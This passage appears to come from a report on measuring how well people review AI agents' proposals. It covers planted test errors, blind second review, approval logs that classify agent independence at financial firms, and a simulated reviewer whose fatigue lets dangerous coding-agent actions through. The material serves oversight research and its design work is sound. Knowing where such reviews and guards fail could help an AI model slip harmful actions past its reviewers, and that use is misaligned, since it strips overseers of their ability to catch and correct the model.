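Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A reviewer who spends four minutes changing one digit may have been checking the stock records, struggling with the screen or answering the phone. In the Finnish experiment, students took between 5 minutes 37 seconds and 39 minutes on the same text. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the edits improved the text. People can also find errors faster without becoming much more accurate, as the earlier experiment with a new interface for reviewing agents showed.

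Time is more useful as a measure of the effort that review takes, provided it includes the time reviewers spend on proposals they leave unchanged. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking is worth the time. In its example, a full check of a financial summary takes 27 minutes, and a missed error leads to 10 hours (600 minutes) of lost time. Checking everything therefore saves time when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The paper tested this rule on an AI reviewer, not on people. The AI checked more as the stated error rate rose, but did not follow the rule.

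An agent's accuracy when working alone does not show how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called READY, in which the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Gain over the unedited proposal

The most direct measure of review is how much better the edited version is than the original. Business forecasters have a name for this, forecast value added. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it as the change in a performance measure that a particular step or person in the forecasting process is responsible for. To calculate it, a company needs the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and period. It also adds a very simple forecast, usually that sales will repeat the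 last period's figure, as a minimum standard. Gilliland illustrates the method like this:

| Step | Average error | Gain over the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last figure | 50% | – |
| Software's forecast | 40% | 10 points |
| Forecast after managers' changes | 42% | −2 points |

Here the managers' changes make the forecast worse, but you couldn't tell that from the final error of 42% alone. Gilliland cites a real case at Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, where the software gained 5 points and the managers' changes lost 2.

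An average across all edits can hide the ones worth keeping. *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add* splits 703 forecast changes by size and finds that the smallest quarter did little to improve accuracy. Larger reductions tended to improve it, while larger increases made it worse. Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance.

Measuring the gain can also improve how people edit. The mattress company Tempur-Pedic used to require its salespeople to adjust every forecast. They made fewer pointless changes after the company challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer's forecast.

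The clinic could do the same with its orders. The agent proposed 400 boxes of gloves and the clinic used 40, so the proposal was off by 360 boxes, while the manager's edited order was right. The minimum standard would be last month's order. To make these comparisons, the software has to keep the agent's original proposal instead of overwriting it. The clinic also has to watch for months when it runs out of gloves, because it will then have used fewer than it needed.

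When each plan is either sound or flawed, the gain is the drop in the number of flawed plans. In the invented example, the gain is 13 (30 − 17) for the original reviewers and zero for the other team.

### Finding out which proposals were flawed

Sales figures eventually show which forecast was closer, but few plans or drafts can be checked against a later result like this. Hospital orders that are quickly re-entered reveal only the errors someone noticed, and the Dartmouth score estimates editing work rather than harm. Organisations therefore need other ways to find out what was wrong with a plan or draft.

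One method is to plant errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known bad outputs among the proposals that reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. The clinic might occasionally show the manager an order with the wrong unit. The software would block the order if the manager let it through.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch two-thirds of the planted errors and 20 real ones, there were probably about 30 real errors, of which they missed about 10. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught far more misspelt numbers than errors of substance, so a test made up of typing mistakes would greatly overstate how well reviewers catch substantive errors.

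Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%.

When reviewers can edit proposals, a test of oversight has to record whether they fixed an error as well as whether they noticed it. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's correct outputs, but their disagreement often did not change their own ratings. A good test should also include sound proposals that look odd, such as a large order of masks before a vaccination day, so that reviewers can't score well by changing everything.

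Reviewers' own opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in their texts, for example by reversing the meaning of a statement. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators who did not, yet most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

Another method is a blind second review. Someone judges both the AI system's original and the edited version without knowing which is which, ideally with plenty of time. For past cases, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing these judgments with what reviewers caught under their normal workload. A fresh reader helps because the first editor may be too lenient. In a study by Snover and colleagues, people who had not seen the machine's output checked sentences that the first editors had already corrected.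 They changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly small slips such as a wrong verb form.

Second reviewers also disagree with each other. The two assessors in the Finnish study agreed 95% of the time on whether an edit was correct and 90% of the time on whether it was necessary. Automatic scorers can miss improvements from editing. The one that Sarti and colleagues tried showed none in the medical texts, where professional translators saw large gains.

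The remaining option is to run the unedited version in a simulation. The plan-editing experiment also used a simulated environment. If the agent works in software, a developer can copy the starting state, run the original plan in one copy and the edited plan in another, and compare the results. Agents can act differently each time they run the same plan, so each version needs several runs. A simulation also includes only what its developer put in, so if the developer leaves out the wholesaler's £1,000 minimum, the manager's order for 4 cases will look like a success.

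### Approval logs and financial agents

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft published in September 2026, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose using several of these measures to check what banks say about their AI agents. A bank would state how independently an agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. Each statement would have to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong.

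The draft defines five levels of agent independence, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every important action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when it is uncertain. To claim T2, a bank needs a log showing that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. An approval button in the software is not enough. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3.

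The evidence for T2 includes the time reviewers take, the edit and rejection rates, what the screen shows about the action and its consequences, and checks on a sample of decisions. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals, which the software intercepts before they take effect.

Classifying an agent by what its reviewers do is a good idea, but the edit rate is the weakest part of the evidence. A very good agent will need few edits, and reviewers who know their edits are being counted can change a few words to look attentive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) improves on this by comparing how often people override the machine with its measured error rate. Even that comparison can mislead. In the invented example, reviewers edited 35 of 100 plans and 30 were flawed. Those rates are close, but 15 of the edits were to sound plans and 10 flawed plans went through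 unedited. The catch rate for planted errors is harder to fake, as long as reviewers cannot recognise the tests.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established what edit rate or approval time separates careful review from reflex. They also ask whether reviewers' responses to planted errors predict their responses to unusual real cases, and call for safeguards to stop employers from using the tests to punish staff.

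### A model of limited attention

More review can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a computer simulation of a reviewer who gets tired. It is not a study of real people. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th, half of them by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

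Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. The rest went ahead without review. If the guard sends too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead unreviewed, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and lets dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
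|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, fewer dangerous actions get through when the reviewer sees only some actions. Turan notes that this follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each action past their capacity, so the simulation is not evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The exact percentages mean little, since they also depend on a weak guard and a small set of actions that only Turan labelled.

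The simulated reviewer can only approve or reject. Editing probably takes more attention. Suppose an edit takes as much attention as three approvals and the reviewer edits a third of the proposals. The average proposal then takes 1.67 times as much attention as an approval, so a capacity of 50 approvals runs out after 30 proposals. But editing might also keep a reviewer more alert than only approving or rejecting, and the model cannot include that effect.

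Turan proposes a study with real reviewers to measure the curve. The Houston pharmacy records are only a rough guide because they depend on voluntary reports. A company that already plants errors could collect better data by recording how many proposals the reviewer had handled before each planted error.
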